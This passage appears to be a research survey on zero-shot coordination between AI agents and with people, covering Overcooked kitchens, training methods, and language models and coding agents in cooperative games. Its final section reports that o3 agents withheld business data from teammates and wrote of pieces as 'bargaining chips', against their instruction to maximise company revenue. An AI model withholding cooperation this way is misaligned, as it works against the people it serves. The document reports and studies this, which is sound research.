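| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop that works if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and serving counter | No |
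| Counter Circuit | A long loop where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them | Yes |

Only the Forced Coordination kitchen requires both players for every soup. In the other kitchens a good partner helps, but a cook can score alone. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone for 1,200 steps could earn roughly 150 points in Coordination Ring and 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. A modest score in these kitchens may therefore come from one cook doing all the work while the partner stays out of the way.

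### Practising with copies or with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to produce much worse teammates than opponents, because a player benefits from an opponent's mistakes but is hurt by a teammate's. In their illustration, a program in a competitive game picks the move with the best worst-case score, 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it tries for a shared reward of 8 but gets 1 when the human doesn't make the matching move.

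To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained neural networks to imitate the players' moves. A new agent practised with one of these imitation models. Another model, trained on different games, stood in for a human in the tests. The new agent did much better with this stand-in than agents that had practised with copies of themselves, although those agents did very well when paired with their own copies.

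Each of sixty people then played in all five kitchens with a single type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In Coordination Ring, for example, self-play agents usually circulated in one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the human filled the other.

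These results have another possible explanation. An imitation model behaves more erratically than a fully trained agent, so an agent that practises with one encounters a wider range of situations. That alone might make it a better partner, even if the model were a poor likeness of a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a varied population of agents hadn't solved the problem. But they accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later work has made that more plausible.

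### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that an agent could become a good partner for people without learning from any human games. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
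3. Freeze the partners so that they can't learn any more.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool.

The separate training runs produce partners with different conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill. The partners never adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different types of agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other type, including an agent trained with a human model, the method Carroll and colleagues had used. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the one trained with a human model. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

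The comparison may be a little unfair to the human-model method. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the practice partner.

They also tested which kind of variety mattered. With a human stand-in, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. Those partners came from 32 separate runs, so they could already have had different conventions. Most of the benefit came from adding partners that were still incompetent or only half competent. These partners leave onions in odd places and stand in the way, which suggests that the new agent gained a lot simply from seeing more kinds of mess. (Half-trained agents may also have conventions that they later abandon, so the test doesn't fully separate the two.)

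This kind of variety doesn't teach an agent what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where the human wants to make tomato soup. It reports that a fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

### Strange situations and clashing conventions

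Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to show how easily researchers can mistake a failure in an unfamiliar situation for a clash of conventions.

As in Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal that Bob has to name. She presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0, each connected to two light bulbs. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so even-numbered bulbs always mean a cat and odd-numbered bulbs a dog.

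Suppose Alice always presses button 1 during training. Bob then sees only bulbs 2 and 3, and learns what each means. If a new partner presses button 4, bulb 8 or 9 lights up, and Bob doesn't know what to do. He could have learned a rule that works with every partner, so the players have no code to disagree about, even though the failure looks like a mismatch between codes.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents separately in this game. The agents did well with their own partners but failed with agents they hadn't trained with. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. The same training wouldn't be enough for Bob in Cat & Dog, where no fixed way of interpreting the lamp works with every partner.

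To find out which problem Overcooked poses, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten with a procedure called state augmentation:

1. Before a block of training, let every pair of agents play together and save every tenth state of the game, meaning the positions of the cooks, onions, dishes and soups.
2. Train each agent with copies of itself as usual, but start each practice game from a randomly chosen saved state.
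3. Repeat this for ten blocks, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

The agents therefore practise in situations that strangers create, but never learn while playing with a stranger. However, they all draw on a shared collection of saved states, which agents from independent laboratories wouldn't have, so the procedure is more useful for diagnosing failures than for preparing agents to meet real strangers.

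The average scores were:

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

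In two kitchens, even ordinary agents had almost no trouble working with unfamiliar partners. In the other three, some pairs of ordinary agents failed almost completely, and state augmentation eliminated these failures.

### What the remaining gaps mean

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, because most failures with strangers come from unfamiliar states. State augmentation removed 87 percent of the performance gap in Forced Coordination, 58 percent in Counter Circuit and only 40 percent in Coordination Ring. The evidence is therefore strongest for Forced Coordination, the one kitchen where neither cook can manage alone, and few failures there seem to come from clashing conventions.

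The figure for Coordination Ring understates the improvement. Cross-play scores more than doubled, from 96 to 198, but self-play scores rose too, so the gap shrank by less than the cross-play gain. Some augmented agents found a faster method that earned about 300 points, while others stayed at 200 to 220. This difference can produce a gap even if no conventions clash. If five agents earn 300 with their own partners, five earn 210, and every mixed pair earns 210, the average is 255 in self-play and 230 in cross-play, which would account for 25 of the 71 points that remain in the gap.

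Conventions could explain some of the rest, since two cooks who circulate in opposite directions will block each other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that its 25 participants also followed a variety of conventions in this kitchen. But the saved states may also have missed some of the situations that strangers create, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

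More recently, Kang, Lee and colleagues nearly closed the gap in Coordination Ring (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026). They trained agents with partners that lost points for approaching certain states and therefore found other ways to do the job. These agents averaged 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play there, though a gap of 78 remained in Counter Circuit. We can't tell from this result what caused the original gap, because partners who take different routes introduce new conventions as well as new states. In a test with 40 people, the method scored highest in all five kitchens, but Kang and colleagues had tuned its settings separately for each environment.

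Their measurements also show that a gap is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that is equally mediocre with everyone has no gap. Fictitious co-play had a gap of only 7 in Coordination Ring, but its agents averaged 166 with strangers, about half as much as the new method. The gaps for ordinary self-play also vary widely between studies. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 10 points with strangers in Kang and colleagues' experiment and 138 in Gessler and colleagues', so the details of training evidently matter a great deal.

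Gessler and colleagues are therefore right that a poor cross-play score in the original game is weak evidence of clashing conventions, though Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit may still contain some. The game is also still useful for finding brittle agents, whatever causes their failures. When Gessler and colleagues played with some publicly available agents in Cramped Room and left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. A person would find it hard to cook with such a partner, even if no convention is involved.

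### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues then designed OvercookedV2, in which familiarity with more states shouldn't be enough. Soups now follow different recipes, and the game picks one at random and displays it on a sign. In their experiments, agents could see no further than two squares away, so one cook might know the recipe while the other did the cooking. Starting positions were random too. Without any randomness, a team could memorise a fixed sequence of moves and ignore what it saw.

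A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The penalty prevents a cook from ignoring its partner and serving two possible recipes in turn, since the gains and losses would cancel out.

There are three kinds of new kitchen, each in a simpler and a harder version:

- **Grounded Coordination** extends Cat & Dog into a longer task. The cook who sees the recipe can invent a signal, such as placing an ingredient on a counter, or pay to press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook.
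- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the cooks can tell whether a delivery was correct. They can try a signal, see what happens and build a shared code from the result.
- **Demo Cook** has neither the button nor the feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to understand the demonstration.

Gessler and colleagues tested four older methods, with the ingredients as the labels that other-play swaps:

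| Layout | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, stranger | State augmentation, stranger | Other-play, stranger | Fictitious co-play, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
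| Demo, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

A negative score means the pair lost more points from wrong deliveries and button presses than it earned from correct deliveries. Agents trained in ordinary self-play used private signals, and an unfamiliar partner that misread them might keep serving the wrong soup or stop working. Fictitious co-play never averaged below zero, but its agents also did poorly in self-play. Its pool was built from only eight agents instead of 32, which may have lowered its scores.

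State augmentation helped substantially only in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, which supports the claim that most of the new tasks require more than familiarity with states. But the test is less conclusive than in the original game, because agents in OvercookedV2 must remember information such as a recipe they saw earlier. An agent that starts a practice game halfway through a task has no memory of how the situation arose, so the augmented training probably prepared it less well for playing with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues report that by November 2026, coding agents had the highest cross-play scores in all six kitchens.

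### Language models in the kitchen

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games in which a pair must trap or escape an opponent. The models chose actions such as "pick up onion", and separate software worked out the individual steps, which removes much of the difficulty of moving around a narrow kitchen.

GPT-4-turbo, the best of the four models and now very old, scored higher than two kinds of trained agents in three of the five kitchens, but those agents were a weak standard. GPT-4-turbo averaged 173 in Cramped Room and 140 in Coordination Ring, while the ordinary self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues averaged 259 and 214. The self-play agents also averaged higher in the other three kitchens, though differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gap.

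GPT-4-turbo looked better with unfamiliar partners. Agashe and colleagues paired it with models that imitate people and compared it with an agent trained specifically to play with such a model. GPT-4-turbo scored higher in nine of ten combinations of kitchen and starting position, although it played only one game in each.

Its results in Hanabi were much weaker, at about 13 points compared with 24 for specialised agents. Agashe and colleagues attribute the difference to what a player has to think about in each game. A model can usually choose a sensible action in Overcooked by looking at the pots, counters and cooks, but in Hanabi it also has to work out what its partner knows and meant. This fits with Gessler and colleagues' point that a fully visible kitchen gives agents little need to communicate.

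Agashe and colleagues also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions to test the skills separately. They asked three questions about each of 66 situations from the four games: one about the state of the game, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next action. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80 percent of the questions about the state of the game, but no model reached 40 percent on the questions about the best next action.

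The questions provide little support for the contrast between the games. Across the four models, Overcooked scores correlated at 0.88 with understanding the state of the game and 0.66 with understanding the partner. With so few models, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.99. Understanding the state of the game correlated even more strongly with Hanabi scores, at 0.95.

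*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how a model can understand its partner and still get in the way. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in kitchens with more complicated recipes. The partners preferred different tasks, such as washing dishes or chopping ingredients, and could switch during a game.

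In the most open kitchen, an existing GPT-4o agent identified its partner's current task correctly 78 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of those correct cases, it still chose or continued a task that didn't fit, such as one its partner was already doing. Goel and colleagues call this the belief-action gap. Their own agent keeps a running estimate of the partner's task and interrupts its plan when the partner does something that contradicts a confident estimate. It identified the partner's task correctly 79 percent of the time, but chose badly in only 20 percent of those cases. With partners who preferred washing and plating, its average score was 1,533, compared with 732 for the existing agent.

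Simply making the model reconsider more often produced similar scores in that kitchen, but required between 43 and 169 new plans per game instead of about two. In Forced Coordination, the interruptions hardly helped. The new agent still chose badly in 42 percent of the decisions where it had identified the partner's task, and its average scores ranged from 0 to 45. Trained agents also did poorly there, averaging between 34 and 64, but they did better than the language models in most of the other settings. Goel and colleagues think the main weakness is now the language model's planning.

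Planning alone can be hard in these kitchens. In *DuoCook* (2026), a single model controls both cooks, so it can't misread a partner or follow a different convention, yet the five models tested completed only 7.5 to 35 percent of the orders. A low score for two separate models in a similar kitchen could therefore come from poor planning. Running the same task with one model controlling both cooks would help show how much coordination adds to the difficulty.

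## Language models with independently developed partners

In 2026, two groups of researchers at Oxford, both including Shashank Chirra and Jakob Foerster, reached nearly opposite results on how well language models coordinate with independently developed partners. Hayler and colleagues found that models failed in games small enough to solve by hand. Chirra and colleagues had newer models write programs to play much larger games. In two of their three games, the best programs coordinated with one another better than agents trained with any of the specialised methods in the comparison.

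### Nine small games

In experiments by Hayler and colleagues, a model either played live, choosing each action from a written description, or wrote a program for both roles in advance. In the prompts, the researchers explained that partners would be independent and asked for a high cross-play score.

Cat & Dog shows why that goal calls for caution. Alice can remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points, or she can use the lamp. If she uses the lamp and Bob guesses, the pair expects 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, where p is the chance that he reads the lamp as she meant it. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, the expected score is 0. Alice should therefore use the lamp only if she is more than 75 percent sure that Bob shares her code. Bob can quit for half a point, so he should guess only if he is more than 52.5 percent sure that they share a code.

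Few of the live models played this way. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on regardless of whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could learn nothing from it under any code. Grok averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself, about the expected score from blind guessing. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, used the safe plan. They removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they quit if they had only the lamp to go on.

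Gemini 3 Pro always used one code, which worked with copies of itself but failed with other models. It wrote in its reasoning that neither code had an inherent advantage and that 5 points were safe, but it still tried for 10. Hayler and colleagues can't tell from such failures whether a model misjudged its partner's beliefs or failed to recognise that the players had no shared code.

They then ran Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 live in nine games. A game counted as a failure if the score fell to a set cutoff, such as 0 in Cat & Dog. The last two columns give the failure rates after the models received a short text of shared principles:

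| Game | What makes it hard | Grok | GPT-5.2 | Grok, principles | GPT-5.2, principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Two equally good codes | 53% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated signalling | Ten rounds in which to build a code | 4% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Scrambled signalling | The same, but the sender can't see the signal it sends | 8% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | One best code, which is not the most obvious one | 23% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
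| Symmetrical Tiny Hanabi | Two best codes and a safe option | 21% | 20% | 3% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | The bridge collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | One player has to wait | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix game | Many equally good matches | 34% | 22% | 3% | 16% |
| Permuted levers | Five equal levers with no shared numbering | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both models fail too often in seven of the nine games, all but Narrow Tunnel and the lever game. The models were playing with copies of themselves, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how they would do with each other. The standard is also strict. Grok's 2 failures in 50 games of repeated signalling count as too many, but its 1 failure in 50 lever games does not. In repeated signalling, Grok averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, while playing safe in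 every round would have earned 50. The failures in Cat & Dog, Tiny Hanabi and the matrix game are much harder to excuse.

### More thought and different words

Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5 mini's average in Cat & Dog fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often imagined a convention that its partner would share. Three newer models chose the safe option, removing the wall, more often at high effort than at low. The rate rose from 0 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 5, from 26 to 49 percent for Grok 4.5, and only from 6 to 11 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and generally stronger than GPT-5.2, yet it chose the safe option far less often.

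Wording also affected the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to quit.

The researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This should have helped, since it could justify using whichever code the model found natural. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5 percent of cases, down from 75 percent. But it turned the lamp on for both animals, behaving as if it had a natural code when it didn't.

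The labels on actions and cards can also give partners a shared code. In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, one player uses an action to tell the other which card it holds. Programs from five different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 points when they played together, mostly because they paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Other-play ignores such labels, so it would choose the safe option, worth 8 points.

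The same habit failed in Cat & Dog. Some programs paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in some ordering, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so paired "cat" with "off". Programs from different models averaged −0.5 when they played together. Alphabetical order is also a fragile basis for a code because it varies by language. In German, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

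A label can even prevent coordination in a game that has a single best answer. In one lever game, two levers were focal points, one because it had the highest reward, 1.01, and the other because it was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs.

### Shared written principles

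Hayler and colleagues also put the same short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, in every model's prompt. It rules out actions that rest on arbitrary conventions. Each model is to check whether a different but equivalent code could replace a signal, and whether players in symmetrical positions could swap the roles a plan assigns them.

In Cat & Dog, giving the models written principles solved the problem. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in all 16 combinations of roles, five games each. They averaged about 3.3 points without help and 4.3 after seeing worked examples from three other games. With the principles, every pairing scored exactly 5. There were too few games to establish whether the examples helped, but the effect of the principles is clear.

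The text also made the models too cautious. In repeated signalling, both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 stopped failing, but their averages dropped to exactly 50 because they played safe in every round and never built a code. On the Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate doubled as each copy waited for the other to step on first. Its average score improved from −150 to −16, since a deadlock lowers the score far less than a collapse. Hayler and colleagues prefer this kind of failure to a confident mismatch, which seems right if a mismatch means a crash, but less obviously right for partners who will work together for months.

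For programs written in advance, the principles raised the cross-play average between different models in Cat & Dog from −0.5 to 4.5 but rarely helped in other games. They did not help live players in a small version of Hanabi. An automated search found a shorter principle, which favours actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have. It worked better than the hand-written principles for Grok 4.1 Fast.

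All of this assumes that independent developers would adopt the same text.

### Programs written for strangers

Chirra and colleagues gave models more time and better tools. A coding agent, in their sense, is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run code, such as Codex or Claude Code. It works like this:

1. The agent receives the rules, a program template and the goal of scoring well with independently written partners. The instructions warn against private conventions.
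2. It writes a policy as a program and tests it in self-play. It can't see the simulator's source code, the internet or any other run.
3. It records why it made each change and what happened, then revises the program.
4. Within two hours it picks the version that it expects to do best with strangers, which need not be the one with the highest self-play score.

The finished program plays without further help from the model. Each model produced six programs in separate runs with differently worded instructions, and Chirra and colleagues paired the programs and ran 1,024 games for each combination.

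In OvercookedV2, the kitchen game that Gessler and colleagues designed to defeat fixed conventions, the gains were large. The cross-play scores were:

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
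| Grounded, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

Some programs still clashed. In the wide test-time kitchen, programs by Claude Opus 5 earned 209 points in self-play but only 120 when paired with one another. Weaker models sometimes did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Luna averaging 8 and 4 points in the two test-time kitchens.

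Those two kitchens are the most interesting because the cooks have to build a code during the game. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the cook who knows the recipe places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. This cook reuses signals that produced the right dish and tries a different one if the partner does nothing. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the receiving cook treats the change as a correction and reinterprets the signal. First-level off-belief learning can't do this.

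Chirra and colleagues also used Yokai, in which two players sort face-down cards into connected groups by colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card and then reveals or places a hint about colours. Either player can end the game, and the pair succeeds only if every group is then complete. A player can see which cards the partner inspected but not their colours, so moving one inspected card next to the other suggests that they match.

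With nine cards and perfect memory, other-play averaged 4.8 with unfamiliar partners, while GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs averaged 4.7, so the advantage is limited to the strongest models. In a version with imperfect memory, other-play scored close to zero, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games.

### Hanabi with human conventions

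In Hanabi, the specialised methods still did better. Coding agents averaged between 18.7 and 19.5 points when paired with programs from other runs of the same model, compared with 24.4 for agents trained with high entropy. Chirra and colleagues suspect that a program has trouble tracking everything a long game implies about the hidden cards.

People who play Hanabi together often agree on conventions beforehand, and a language model can read those conventions. Chirra and colleagues gave the agents the first level of the H-group conventions, the same collection that shaped the human games behind Dizdarević and colleagues' stand-ins. They tested the programs with two of those stand-ins and with Will-Hanabi, a hand-built program that follows the first-level rules:

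| Agent | Other runs of the same method | Human stand-ins | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on Astra | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
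| Hybrid based on Fable | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The written conventions brought both models close to the 21.1 points that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. The models also learned the finesse from them. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs began a finesse in 43 percent of the situations that allowed it and completed it in 32 percent. Without the conventions, the programs almost never tried one. With the human stand-ins, however, the conventions helped Astra only slightly and may have hurt Fable. Weaker models had trouble turning the text into a working program. GPT-5.6 Luna's cross-play score fell from 13.2 to 0.9 when it received the conventions.

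The hybrid method combines the two approaches. A neural network trains in self-play with high entropy, and a second term in its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) pulls it towards the program's choices:

loss = self-play loss − 0.2 × log(probability that the network gives to the program's action).

If the network gives the program's action a probability of 90 percent, the extra penalty is about 0.02, and at 50 percent it is about 0.14. The program thus steers the network towards human conventions, while the network learns to track hidden cards through long practice. The hybrids nearly matched the specialised methods in cross-play and had the highest scores with both outside partners. Their lead with the human stand-ins is less certain than it appears in the table, because level-4 off-belief learning averaged 21.0 in Dizdarević and colleagues' own test.

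### What could explain the difference

Newer models account for much of the difference. Chirra and colleagues had some models write a program in a single pass without running it, as Hayler and colleagues had done. GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs still beat the strongest trained agents in nine of ten settings, all except Hanabi.

Testing and revising the programs raised scores further. In the simple demonstration kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 151 with a single pass to 191 after revision for GPT-6 Astra, and from 88 to 174 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across three models and ten settings, revised programs beat single-pass ones in 25 of 30 comparisons. First drafts written with the same tools but before any feedback won only 8 of 30, so the benefit seems to come from the trials rather than the tools.

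Practice in self-play helps programs work with unfamiliar partners because it can reveal that a program is badly written, even though self-play usually leads to private codes. On the Brittle Bridge, DeepSeek V3.2's programs in the earlier study averaged −598 even in self-play, and a few trial games would have revealed the problem.

Writing a policy in advance doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. Hayler and colleagues found that written programs relied on arbitrary codes more than live players did. In one of their games, a player points to a card in the partner's hand by showing one of its own. Models playing live, from four companies, won 92 to 100 percent of these games, depending on the type of hint needed, and usually chose the hints that people choose. The programs used each card's position in a sorted list as a code, and did poorly. Neither study used the newest models to compare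 the two ways of playing on the same task.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Playing Cat & Dog live, it removed the wall at most 11 percent of the time. In the simple grounded kitchen, which poses a similar choice, its single-pass programs averaged 130 with one another, so repeated testing can't explain its success. The small penalty for playing safe might explain it instead. Pressing the button that reveals the recipe loses 5 points, while a delivery gains or loses 20. If one press serves one delivery, a private signal is worth the risk only when the partner is more than 87.5 percent likely to understand it, compared with 75 percent in Cat & Dog, so the cautious choice is easier to accept in the kitchen.

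Chirra and colleagues' results depended on the instructions they gave. When they asked only for a high self-play score, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. But the instructions don't explain why their results differ from the earlier study's, because that study had also told its models to prepare for strangers.

Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for the models' scores. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models about OvercookedV2, Claude Fable 5.1 named all six kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any or describe their coordination problems, yet the two had similar scores. No model could redraw a kitchen exactly. The models' agents also did well in two new kitchens, where GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 with one another, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. A model may still use knowledge that it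 can't recite when asked.

In Hanabi, however, the models could recall most of the H-group conventions. Fable's programs scored 14.9 with Will-Hanabi without being given those conventions, about three times as much as off-belief learning. The obvious reason is that the models were familiar with how people play.

Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from moving to games that offer feedback or an easy way to be understood.

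### How different the partners were

Most of the high scores come from pairing programs written by the same model. Programs written by different models also cooperated in OvercookedV2 and Yokai, and they scored higher than separate runs of the best earlier method did when paired with each other. The strongest of these pairings was usually GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Because the two models come from different companies, their results are better evidence of cooperation between independently developed partners than repeated runs of a single training program.

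They still have a lot in common. Both learned from vast amounts of human writing and code, and both received the same template, description of the rules and warning about private conventions. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. This defence is fair when the eventual partner has the same background, but weaker for a robot with a different kind of controller or for partners who have been told different things about the task. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) studies the second case with games in which each player sees its own inaccurate version of the rewards. A common task description removes that difficulty.

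One of Claude Fable 5.1's own records shows how a program can seem ready when it isn't. While working on the simple test-time kitchen, the model wrote several alternative partners to test its program with. Some couldn't read the program's signal, so the model added a rule for switching to another signal. The program was still incompatible with a partner that signalled by the number of markers, even though it scored a steady 180 in self-play.

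No people played with any of these programs. The Hanabi stand-ins and Will-Hanabi come closest to human partners, but Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. Other-play scored much lower in Hanabi with people than with unfamiliar agents, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

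## Sharing information and work when helping is free

Teamwork also depends on noticing that a partner needs something and sending it. Yadav and colleagues tried to make this as easy as possible. In their imaginary company, ten copies of one language model hold different pieces of business data, and all have instructions to maximise the company's revenue.

A run lasts 20 rounds, and each agent acts once per round. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Every agent always has two tasks. Each task needs four random pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds what. Requests and replies are free and unlimited, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it completes.

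The best plan is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Answers arrive in time for an agent's next turn, so a task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in a run. A simple program that followed this plan averaged 204, slightly more because some later tasks needed no requests once pieces had spread.

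None of the eight language models came close to the ceiling without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reaching 79 percent of it, while o3-mini reached 50 percent and o3, a stronger model from the same company, reached only 17 percent. That comparison inspired the title *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, but the stronger of the two Gemini models easily beat the weaker one. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and score was 0.16, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

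### Separating asking from sending

A low total doesn't reveal whether agents failed to ask, failed to reply or failed to submit. Yadav and colleagues therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time:

1. In the baseline, the agents do everything themselves.
2. With requests automated, software asks the listed holders for every missing piece. The agents decide whether to reply, so a low score should mean that they are unwilling to send.
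3. With replies automated, software answers every request truthfully. The agents still have to ask and submit, so a low score should mean that they do this badly.

The scores, as percentages of the ceiling, were:

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
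| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once software made requests for it, so its agents seem to answer readily but ask poorly. o3 did well once software replied for it, so its agents evidently knew how to ask and submit. GPT-4.1-mini was poor at both asking and answering. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task and chose to withhold information.

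### Whether the agents were really withholding

The private notes that agents wrote each round give direct evidence of bargaining by o3. Of o3's notes, 39 percent contained language about withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although agents in this company have no need to bargain.

The case against o3-mini is much weaker. Only 0.1 percent of its notes contained such language, even though those runs averaged just 27 tasks. In the baseline it answered 95 percent of requests. Its score fell by two-thirds when software made the requests instead. That drop would be odd if the software only removed a possible source of mistakes, so something about the automated requests must have made the agents behave worse.

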